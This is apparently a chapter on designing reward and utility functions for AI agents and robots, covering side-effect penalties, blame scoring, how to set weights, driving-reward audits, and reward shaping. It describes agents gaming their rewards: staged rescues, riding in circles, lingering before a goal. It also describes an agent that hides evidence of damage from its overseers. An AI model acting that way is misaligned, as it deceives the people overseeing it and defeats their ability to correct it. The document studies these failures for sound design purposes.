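Some of the changes an agent makes are the purpose of its task. In MIRI's 2016 talk, Yudkowsky imagined an agent that cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient dies anyway, so that the death statistics stay the same. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo the task's benefits in this way, but it also removes the incentive to undo harm. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the wind would then knock over a vase, the robot is penalized as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. They conclude that no existing baseline prevents an agent from undoing the benefits of its task while still allowing it to undo harm.

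Chaotic systems cause a different failure. If moving a robot's arm can alter next year's weather, almost any action leads to a world very different from the baseline. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent then has no reason to avoid rearranging the atmosphere, since all the molecules would end up somewhere else anyway. Lindner and colleagues note that a high λ would stop such an agent from acting at all, while a low one might fail to distinguish a hurricane from a harmless change in the weather. Better predictions make this worse, because the agent foresees more of its effects. Comparing probabilities of outcomes instead of single histories might help, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this.

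Yudkowsky also warned that an agent might try to make everything look as if it had done nothing, even to the people watching it. A courier that broke a lamp could reduce its measured impact by hiding the pieces and substituting a similar lamp. This failure is especially bad because the designer relies on seeing mistakes to correct the function.

Inaction isn't always a safe baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road will crash if the driving agent does nothing, so an agent judged against that outcome would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen, and no value of λ would fix this.

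Penalizing the agent's potential influence has similar problems. Amodei and colleagues would prefer a cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. But a standard measure of influence, called empowerment, counts how many distinguishable results the agent can produce, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives it only one bit of empowerment. A robot trying to reduce its empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

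These problems remain largely open. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly studied unrequested changes by testing finished agents, not by changing how they train them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favors for one another, some of which can break things for an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of these risky favors that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favors agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. An automatic check that reported errors afterwards seemed to help agents keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to do them. Like the penalty in *RLVP*, the penalty for harming the absent team covers a harm the researchers had already identified, so it doesn't address the unforeseen harms that catch-all penalties were meant to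 cover.

### Who caused the situation

A utility function can include every relevant condition of the world and still omit how those conditions came about. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that gets 0.5 points when it has rescued a child from a lake and loses 0.2 when a child is in the water. If the robot adds up its scores and is confident that it can rescue the child, it gains 0.3 points by pushing the child in and then carrying out the rescue, compared with nothing for leaving the child alone.

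Yun and colleagues propose scoring the whole sequence of situations with a rule that reflects the robot's responsibility. They list nine properties such a rule might have:

- Non-recovery: later events can't make up for a loss.
- Loss conservation: if adding events lowers the score, those events score zero or less on their own.
- Redundancy: repeating the same events changes the score by less each time.
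- Independence: situations that never arise don't affect the score.
- Decreasing benefits: each further gain is smaller.
- Increasing losses: each further loss is larger.
- Zero initialization: a sequence of one situation scores 0.
- Value initialization: a sequence of one situation scores that situation's utility.
- Weak additivity: adding a good situation never lowers the score, and adding a bad one never raises it.

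No rule can have all nine properties, since zero and value initialization contradict each other unless every situation has a utility of 0. Yun and colleagues try three rules. The first averages the utilities. The second, a blame score, adds up the negative utilities after the starting situation and divides the total by the number of bad situations in the whole sequence. The third also divides each negative utility by the number of times that situation has occurred so far.

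| Starting with a child in the water | Average | Blame | Blame, reduced for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot rescues the child | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| It rescues the child, then pushes the child in and repeats the rescue | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| It goes home | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The average doesn't distinguish the genuine rescue from the staged one, but both blame scores do. Neither blame score gives credit for a rescue, so the robot can't gain by creating the need for one.

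The blame scores work less well if the child starts out dry. One push followed by a rescue then scores −0.2 under either rule. A second push and rescue leaves the ordinary blame score at −0.2, because the rule divides twice the loss by twice as many bad situations. The third rule's score rises to −0.15, so a robot that has pushed the child in once can improve its score by doing it again. This contradicts Yun and colleagues' claim that the third rule satisfies non-recovery. Adding up the losses without dividing would fix the problem.

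Neither blame score depends on who caused the situation. The rules take only a list of situations as input, so the robot gets as much blame for a child who slips into the lake as for one it pushed in. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that blame involves causes and intentions, and they present their rules as preliminary.

A designer can remove the incentive to stage rescues more simply by scoring the child's safety instead of the rescue, much as Russell and Norvig would score a clean floor instead of the dirt collected. A child who never falls in then counts for at least as much as one the robot pulls out. Responsibility still matters if the robot could keep two children from falling in by pushing a third. A function that only counts the children who end up in the water would score the push higher. A designer who objects has to include the robot's actions in the outcome and decide how much worse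 it is to push a child in than to let one fall.

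## Can designers set the weights correctly?

A penalty of 200 points for damage looks severe beside 100 points for a delivery. The designer can check by working out how much risk of damage the courier robot will accept under it. Suppose every trip by the stairs ends in one of two ways. Either the robot delivers the parcel undamaged, which scores 91.5 after subtracting 8.5 for energy and time, or it falls, breaks and delivers nothing, which scores −208.5. Staying parked scores 0. Going and staying have the same expected utility when the chance of success, p, satisfies

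91.5p − 208.5(1 − p) = 0

so p = 208.5/300 = 0.695. The robot will therefore set out even if 30% of its trips end with a broken robot and a stranded parcel. A client who agreed to "200 for damage" probably didn't mean that.

The designer can also start from an acceptable risk and work back to the weight.

| Share of trips that may end in damage | Damage weight at which going and staying score the same |
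|---|---|
| 50% | 83 |
| 30.5% | 200 |
| 5% | 1,730 |
| 1% | 9,050 |
| 0.1% | 91,400 |

A client who tolerates one breakage in a thousand trips needs a damage weight over 450 times as large as the designer's. A designer who tests the robot on the original four plans won't notice the problem, because the robot takes the corridor at any damage weight above 55. The error will show up later, in a building where a dangerous staircase is the only route.

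The weights on energy and time can also be too high. If the designer multiplies both by k, the corridor scores 90 − 9k, the stairs 75 − 8.5k and the careful plan 96 − 48k. Once k passes 10, all three totals are negative and the robot never leaves its dock. A programmer could make a larger error just by measuring time in seconds instead of minutes and keeping the weight at half a point, which would subtract 300 points for the corridor's ten minutes.

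### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for eliciting utilities can be run in reverse to infer a tolerance for risk from a finished function. Knox and colleagues call p the indifference point, and used it to examine reward functions for cars that learn to drive. They reviewed 19 papers and studied 10 of them (from 2017 to 2020) closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. They could test nine of the 10 functions, but not the tenth, because collisions appeared to be impossible in that paper's task.

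Knox and colleagues began with a simpler comparison, between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine functions scored the crashing car higher. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, which they say should not have to meet real-world safety standards.) The totals depend on assumptions about speed and distance, which they list for each paper. Here are three of the seven and one function that scored the parked car higher.

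| Task of the reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA function gives 1 point for each meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, so another fiftieth of a millimeter of progress makes up for the damage. The roundabout function subtracts 10 points for a collision, but a car at the ideal speed gains 5 points every tenth of a second, so it recovers the loss in about a fifth of a second. The 2020 function subtracts 50 points for either a collision or running out of time, but it also penalizes the car throughout the run for going slower than the desired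 speed, so a parked car ends up thousands of points behind a crashed one.

The intersection function ranks the three runs correctly, but its indifference point shows how little safety it requires:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 0.835

Under this function, a car should go even if one crossing in six ends in a collision. To compare this with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance. For every crash, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips and half of an unsuccessful one, so

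km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The crossing is about 20 meters long, which gives one collision every 0.11 km.

The strictest of the nine functions belonged to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving among pedestrians. It allows one collision every 1.02 km. (The paper prints this function's crash score as −515.71, but the formula beside it gives about −2,342, which matches the 1.02 km.) Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol. LeTS-Drive's function allows a crash rate 2,000 times as high. Police reports miss many minor collisions, so the ratio is rough, but the estimate for drunk teenagers would have to be 2,000 times too low to close the gap.

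Even LeTS-Drive's 1.02 km depends on a time limit, not only on a judgment about safety. Its function gives no points for arriving, so a typical successful trip scores −31.4. Driving outscores parking only because a parked car loses a point a second until the limit of 120 seconds. With a 240-second limit, the break-even point would be a collision every 0.42 km. If a parked car lost nothing, parking would outscore even a collision-free trip. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers chose most such limits to keep training manageable and never meant them as part of the task.

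### Eight checks on a reward function

The two comparisons belong to a list of eight checks.

| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the function reward a way of driving instead of a result? | Clearly so in 13 of 19, for example by rewarding a central position in the lane |
| Does it rank pairs of runs as people would? | 7 of 9 failed |
| Does its indifference point match the risk people accept? | All 9 failed |
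| Do trained agents exploit a loophole in it? | No blatant cases; a racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Does it omit a factor people care about? | All 10 did |
| Do two of its factors count the same thing? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by watching what agents learned from it? | Yes, for all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem, such as when a run ends? | 9 of 10 did |

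A function that fails one of the first four checks is flawed, and failing one of the others is a warning. In the journal version, Knox and colleagues also count a missing factor as a flaw. They compared the functions with their own list of eight factors, and admit that deciding whether a function covers "passenger experience" is highly subjective.

One example of double counting is a function with one penalty for collisions and another for repair bills. Both cover damage to the car, so the function penalizes that damage twice. The designer can't delete either penalty, because the collision penalty also covers injured pedestrians and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving. The remedy is to split the collision penalty into its parts and remove only the part for damage to the car.

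The second and third checks are the most useful for setting weights, because they need no training runs. A designer only has to write down three outcomes, add up their scores and solve for p. If the CARLA team had done this, they would have seen that a crash scored 501 points more than leaving the car parked.

The checks also reveal errors that no weight can fix. Knox and colleagues consider a factor that measures progress as the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway has the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi, but changing the weight on progress changes both scores equally.

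The factors are also hard to weigh against each other because they come in different units. Breaking a traffic law might lead to a fine, hours in court or time in jail. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing everything in money, and were surprised by how many prices already exist. For instance, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Governments use such figures to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death.

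This would help the courier's designer. If a delivery is worth $5 to the client and a repair costs $500, damage should weigh 100 times as much as delivery, or 10,000 points. The robot would then use the stairs only if fewer than about one trip in 110 ended in damage. The client can look up the price of a repair more easily than they can judge whether "200 points" is the right weight. But some harms, such as frightening a passenger, have no market price, so the designer would still have to estimate their weights by asking people what they would pay to avoid them.

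### Penalties that stop the agent from moving

The obvious objection to heavier penalties is that they can keep an agent from practicing while it is still learning. Suppose a beginner robot breaks on half its trips by the stairs. Even with the original weight of 200, an average trip scores −58.5, so the robot learns to stay parked and never gets the practice that would make it safer. With a weight of 91,400, taking the stairs would score worse than staying parked until the robot could already climb them safely 999 times out of 1,000. In the SafeLife experiments on side effects, Turner and colleagues found that the agent stopped moving once they raised the penalty far enough.

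Knox and colleagues accept that a learner can get stuck in this way, but they object to solving the problem with lenient penalties. How lenient the penalty has to be depends on the agent's current skill. In the courier example, a robot that fails half the time will practice only if the weight is below 83. Once it fails 5% of the time, it will keep moving at any weight up to 1,730. The weight is supposed to describe what the client wants, so it shouldn't change whenever the robot improves.

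Knox and colleagues propose two alternatives. The designer can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that moving is worthwhile from the beginning. Or the designer can set the true weight according to the risk that people accept, start training with a smaller one, and raise it step by step to the true value as the agent improves. The agent then finishes training on the function the designer believes in. Knox and colleagues don't test either method, and they leave it to future work to show that agents can learn well from functions that pass the checks.

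Their reply is right about what the function should express. If a car crashes on every sixth trip, leaving it parked is the correct decision, and a function that sends it out anyway is wrong, however much the car might learn. A parked robot is evidence of a bad weight only if the robot is already competent. The courier, for example, could deliver by the corridor 90% of the time with no damage, but it stayed in its dock because someone had set the penalty for each minute too high.

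### Experts tuning by trial and error

Most designers set weights by trial and error rather than calculating them. They write a function, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, then adjust the numbers and repeat. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had designed their most recent reward function this way.

To see how well people design rewards, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning try it for an hour each. Seventeen were PhD students, and the rest were mostly master's students and advanced undergraduates. The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and was supposed to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.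 Participants had to choose only four numbers, one reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. The first 12 participants had so much trouble on a six-by-six grid that the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

Of the 30 final functions, 25 were correct when the food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 14 were correct when the two were in opposite corners. A function counted as correct if the best behavior under it was also best for the real task. So 53% of the participants submitted a function that described the wrong task in at least some layouts.

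One participant, whose reasoning was typical, gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Under this function the agent should stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable on its own. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent gets there without becoming thirsty and scores 2.7 points on the way. It then eats for about ten steps, scoring 10, and walks back hungry and thirsty, losing 9. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, compared with 8.4 if it had stayed at the water.

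According to Booth and colleagues, this was the main cause of incorrect functions. In their study, 83% of participants rated how good each situation was in itself, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The same mistake is easy to make with the courier. Half a point a minute looks trivial next to 200 for damage, but it adds up to 30 points over the hour the careful plan takes. That is five times what the plan gains over the corridor from its better chance of delivery.

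Trial and error also produced functions that suited one algorithm and failed with others. Booth and colleagues studied the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts. They used three standard algorithms to retest every function these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a function they had rejected did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a function that later scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, and submitted one that scored 1,031. This test is demanding, because a participant could fail it even by choosing the best function for the algorithm they were using. But it shows that good results with one algorithm are weak evidence that the weights are right.

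A larger experiment without participants supports this. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the agreement was only 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. The first result is partly expected, since discounting changes which behavior earns the most. But the learning rate has nothing to do with what anyone wants from the agent, so a designer who tunes weights until training goes well may be fitting them to the learning rate instead of to what the client wants.

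These results are limited evidence about a client's trade-offs, because the task had only one thing of value and the researchers told participants what it was. A function that gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and the available algorithms could learn from it. Nearly everyone (97%) added rewards meant to help the agent learn, and those rewards caused the errors. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. The study is strong evidence against mixing the two, but it doesn't test whether people can judge how many minutes of delay are as bad as a scratch on the robot. That judgment could well be harder, since a designer has no true score to check it against.

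### A score for the designer's draft

One kind of help is to show designers how well a draft agrees with someone who knows the task. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert compares pairs of runs, or pairs of gambles over runs, and a program checks which option in each pair the draft function scores higher. The coefficient is

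(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the function and the expert agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number that only the function scores as equal, and Y the number that only the expert considers equal. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The courier on the stairs has four options: a clean delivery, staying parked, a fall that breaks the robot, and a gamble with a 99% chance of the clean delivery and a 1% chance of the fall. A client who tolerates one breakage in a thousand would rather leave the robot parked than take the gamble. With a damage weight of 200, the gamble scores 88.5 and parking scores 0. The function therefore ranks one of the six pairs differently from the client, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. With a weight of 91,400, the gamble scores −823.5, which puts it below parking and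 raises the coefficient to 1.

Without the gamble, both weights would get a perfect 1, because both rank a clean delivery above parking and parking above a fall. An expert who only compares videos of single runs can therefore approve a function that tolerates far too much risk. The coefficient also counts all disagreements equally, so preferring a crash to a parked car lowers it no more than a disagreement over two nearly identical runs.

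The 2025 study tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, using the same hunger and thirst task. They saw a ranking of 12 runs and then chose the better of two ready-made functions, over several rounds.

| Help offered | Chose the better function | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The two functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Functions, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

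Guessing would give 50%, so without help these practitioners did only a little better than chance. The improvement is large, but the study's conditions favored the coefficient. The researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the task's true score, which they also used to judge which function was better, so the coefficient nearly revealed the answer to participants. They also didn't count the time a real expert would need to rank the runs.

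In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) made the task more realistic by having 11 practitioners with graduate degrees set eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better run in each of 148 pairs of videos. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each change to the weights, all participants could see the total their function gave to each run, and six could also see the coefficient.

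Agents trained on the final functions of those six touched down on the pad in 63% of landings, compared with 20% for the other five participants. The group with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, even though the coefficient only summarized information that both groups could already see. But the groups were tiny. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 points, which is possible with five people only if one participant's function succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more participant in that group had succeeded, the gap would have been about half as large.

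The coefficient also saved little work. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore went on to have a program set the weights, by maximizing a smooth version of the coefficient:

average of y × tanh(α × (total for run 1 − total for run 2))

Here y is 1 if the expert preferred run 1 and −1 if the expert preferred run 2, and α controls how sharply the function responds to a difference in totals. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, a pair that the expert labeled by mistake has a limited effect on the weights. In the usual method of learning from comparisons, the penalty for disagreeing with a label keeps growing with the difference in totals. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, mistaken labels don't change which function is best, as long as the expert is right more often than wrong on every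 pair. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, the new method matched or beat the usual one.

### Letting a language model do the tuning

Systems like Eureka automate the whole cycle by having a language model write and revise the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, examines which parts of these systems matter. It rebuilds 14 published methods in one program and compares six of them with the same amount of training. REvolve, which keeps several populations of candidate functions, did best on three of the four sets of simulated tasks, but the methods otherwise performed similarly.

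The study then tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that scored highest during training, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidate functions by success at the task
- letting the model see the last four rounds of its work

Many of the researchers' own ideas made no clear difference. Gains also shrank in later rounds, probably because most of the functions were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the coefficients. A short search over combinations of simple choices produced two new methods, which ranked first and second across 21 tasks.

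These systems are good at finding weights that raise a benchmark's score. To see whether the score reflected what people wanted, two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark was 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks, 0.36 for robots that assist patients, and 0.26 for humanoid robots. The study was small and the raters came from the research team, but some of the failures were obvious. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

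In that case, better weights on the existing factors couldn't have helped, because success depended on a force that the score didn't penalize enough and that isn't visible on video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving any automatic judge the measurements it needs, such as contact force or speed.

The humanoid benchmark's hand-written functions for walking and crawling gave high scores to flailing robots. To show that the learning algorithm wasn't to blame, the researchers wrote simple scripts that made the robot hop backward or rock in place, and these scored about as high. This was the second of Knox and colleagues' checks, applied after the fact. The designers could have found the flaw without training anything, by writing down one absurd way to cross the room and adding up its score.

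## Can a robot learn from success and failure alone?

A robot can learn from success and failure alone if it already succeeds some of the time, but it usually can't if it starts from scratch. Suppose the courier robot has to choose among four directions 20 times in a row, and only one sequence gets the parcel to the desk. There are 4²⁰ sequences, so a robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion tries. At ten minutes a try, the first success would take about 21 million years. A simulator that ran a million tries a second would need about 13 days, but ten more choices would raise that to about 36,500 years.

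A goal indicator is a sparse reward that scores every failure the same, which makes it hard to learn from. The courier gets 0 if it never leaves its dock and 0 if it drops the parcel a meter from the desk, so it has no reason to repeat the better attempt. Real tasks can be completed by many routes, which makes success more likely, but the chance of success still falls quickly as the number of choices that have to go right increases.

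In 2017, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay, which lets a robot learn from some of its failures. If the courier leaves the parcel at the wrong desk, the algorithm stores the run a second time as a successful delivery to that desk. This helps a robot that takes its destination as an input, because much of what it learns about reaching one desk applies to others. It helps less with failures that don't resemble any useful goal, such as lying at the bottom of the stairs.

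### Rewards for progress and their loopholes

The older remedy is reward shaping, which adds reward for apparent progress. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used it to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. The courier would do the same if it earned 1 point for each meter it moved toward the desk and lost nothing for moving back. A lap that takes it 10 meters closer and 10 meters back earns 10 points, so ten laps earn as much as a delivery.

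A robot can also put off reaching the goal because the reward stops when it gets there. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (Li, Bhimwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in DoubleBee, a robot with two wheels and two propellers. It climbs steps by driving at them while the propellers carry part of its weight. A training run lasts up to 600 control steps, or 12 seconds. The robot earned about 9 points per control step without making any progress, mostly for good posture and use of its propellers. Reaching the goal earned 1,000 points and ended the run. With 500 control steps left, finishing at once would earn 1,000 points, while waiting until the last moment to finish would earn about 5,500.

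Li and colleagues now add 9 points for every step left when the robot finishes, so finishing at once earns 5,500, the same as waiting. The robot still has reasons to hurry, because training discounts later rewards, it might fall over while it waits, and stalling near the target incurs a separate penalty.

Subtracting points for every step, as the courier's composite does for every minute, removes the incentive to linger but can encourage crashing. If a crash ends the run and its penalty is small, crashing early avoids all the later deductions. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, trained a mobile robot that lost no points for collisions. They scaled its step rewards to run from −1 to 1 instead of from −1 to 0 so that it wouldn't learn to crash immediately, though positive step rewards can make lingering attractive again. The other solution is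 to make the penalty for failure larger than all the time deductions it could avoid. At half a point a minute with a 60-minute limit, any failure that ends the courier's run needs a penalty of more than 30 points.

### Shaping that leaves the best behavior unchanged

The obvious repair for circling is to take back, when the robot moves away, whatever it earned by moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a general version of this repair is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the desk. For a step from s to s′, the robot then receives an extra reward of

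F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle of the run appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last potentials remain. The first is the same for every plan, because every plan starts in the same place. If the last is zero, the extra reward adds the same constant to every plan and can't change which one is best.

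If the courier starts 20 meters from the desk, with no discounting and a potential equal to minus its distance from the desk, a direct run earns 20 extra points. A run that gets to 15 meters, strays back to 18, then reaches 10 and finally 0 also earns 5 − 3 + 8 + 10 = 20. A lap that ends where it began earns nothing. The robot gets feedback at every step but can't gain extra points by taking detours.

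Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that extra reward of any other form may make a worse behavior optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced well-known shaping failures to such rewards and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies. The original theorem lets designers safely follow Booth and colleagues' advice to use one function to define the task and another to help the algorithm learn.

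The guarantee depends on how runs end. If the courier falls on the stairs 2 meters from the desk and the run stops there, it has collected 18 extra points, while a robot that stayed parked has collected none. The shaping therefore rewards falling near the desk more than staying parked. The designer can fix this by giving every final state a potential of 0, including the state in which time runs out, so that every run collects the same 20 extra points.

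The theorem also applies only if the shaping term matches its formula exactly. In *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026) train robot arms on a sum of a success bonus, a shaping term, and penalties for large actions, joint movement, collisions and time. Their shaping term is a weight times (Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), without the discount factor, although they discount later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Compared with the theorem's formula, this adds 1% of the next state's potential, times the weight, at every step. If the potential is positive and highest near the goal, the robot gets a small reward for staying there. The difference is probably harmless over their runs of 24 or 48 steps, but the theorem no longer rules out the robot exploiting the shaping term.

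Even exact shaping guarantees only that the best behavior stays the best, and a learner may never find it. Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, trained a navigator for a 25-centimeter walking robot in an S-shaped maze. When the reward depended on straight-line distance to the exit, the robot walked toward the exit and pressed against the wall in between. A robot rewarded only for changes in distance, as the theorem allows, could get stuck in the same way, since it has to move away from the exit first to get out. Singh and Makhabel instead solved the maze in advance, placed ten waypoints along the solution, and rewarded progress from one to the next. The navigator then succeeded in all of its last 100 evaluation runs, and in all 7 runs when it steered the full simulated robot.

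Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, use a different rule for Spot, a four-legged robot that has to find its way without a map:

progress reward = weight × max(closest distance so far − present distance, 0)

The robot earns nothing more by circling after its first approach, and it isn't penalized for backing out of a dead end. But it can still collect reward on its way into the dead end, and Liang, Ardalan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a limited view will often take the nearby reward first. They add a time penalty to discourage these detours. A failed run that nearly reaches the goal also collects almost as much progress reward as a success, so the designer needs a separate bonus for finishing.

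### A robot with a long table of weights

Many robot builders still write rewards as long weighted sums. *Space Robotics Bench* (Orsula, Geist and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated tasks for rovers, spacecraft and robot arms, and every task has a reward of this kind. These rewards typically penalize jerky motion, high contact forces and propellant use. Orsula and colleagues warn that hand-written rewards may push a robot toward the solutions its designers had in mind and away from better ones.

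DoubleBee's reward shows how many numbers such a sum can involve. These are its main terms, with signs to separate rewards from penalties.

| Term | Weight or points |
|---|---|
| Progress to the goal, height gained, forward progress, settled climb | +2 each |
| Staying within 60° of upright | +0.5 |
| Vertical thrust while leaning | +1.5 |
| Keeping thrust vertical, upward thrust at a step | +2 each |
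| Vertical thrust, relative to 70% of body weight | +1.5 |
| Tilt of more than 3.6° | −4.5 |
| Electrical energy | −4 |
| Downward thrust | −3 |
| Roll and pitch | −1 |
| Stalling near the target | −6 |
| Reaching the goal | +1,000 points, plus 9 for each step left |
| Propeller collision | −30 points |
| Leaving the arena | −10 points |

The table covers damage, energy, the goal and time, like the courier's composite, but many of its terms are there to teach the robot to climb, so a client can't infer from the weights how much each outcome matters. For example, a propeller collision subtracts 30 points, which the robot can gain by balancing for less than a tenth of a second. The robot avoids collisions mainly because they end the run, after which it can't gain any more points.

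Li and colleagues tested the energy weight by training five versions of the robot from the same starting point. Three of the results, for steps 6 centimeters high, were:

| Energy weight | Runs that cleared at least one step | Average energy in runs that climbed one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% | 740 joules |
| 4 | 39.8% | 658 joules |
| 8 | 11.8% | 505 joules |

They chose a weight of 4, which cut the energy used per climb by 11% but lost about a quarter of the climbs. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the robot is for. At that weight, the real robot cleared two 6-centimeter steps in 8 of 10 trials. The collapse at a weight of 8 is hard to interpret. Climbing may no longer have been worth the energy under that function, or it may still have been worthwhile but the robot lost the skill during training.

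A simple success label would also have to be defined carefully. DoubleBee gets its goal bonus only if it is close enough to the target, at the right height, upright and not spinning. When Li and colleagues rescored the same runs by horizontal distance alone, they counted up to 6.3 times as many successes. In many of the extra "successes", the robot had fallen over near the goal or was still spinning.

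### A robot that practiced with success labels

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and controls a pair of robot arms. In the paper of the same name, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) have people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and turn the label into a reward:

- −1 for every step before the last
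- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant

The same three-line reward applies to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. A successful attempt scores the negative of the number of steps it took, so the reward counts both the goal and time, and C sets how much one weighs against the other. It has no term for damage or energy.

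If the courier used this reward, with one step per minute, the corridor would score −10 − 0.10C, the stairs −5 − 0.05C and the careful plan −60 − 0.04C. The one-in-ten chance of damage does not affect these scores. The stairs beat the corridor for every C because they are faster and more likely to lead to a delivery. They also beat the careful plan as long as C is below 5,500.

The people who label the attempts can account for some damage by counting it as failure. In the espresso task, an attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee or drops the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds. Suppose the courier's client also counted any run with damage as a failure. If damage and failed delivery are independent, the robot then succeeds on the stairs 85.5% of the time, and it takes the corridor for any C between about 111 and 833. But a label has only two values, so a scratch must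 count as either a complete failure or nothing. Energy still doesn't count, except when saving time also saves energy.

A single label at the end of a run says little about which movements were good, so Amin and colleagues train a second network to estimate, at each moment, how many steps remain until success. It gives very low values to situations that lead to failure. Suppose it predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The value of those ten steps, compared with what the network expected, is

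−10 + (−80) − (−100) = +10

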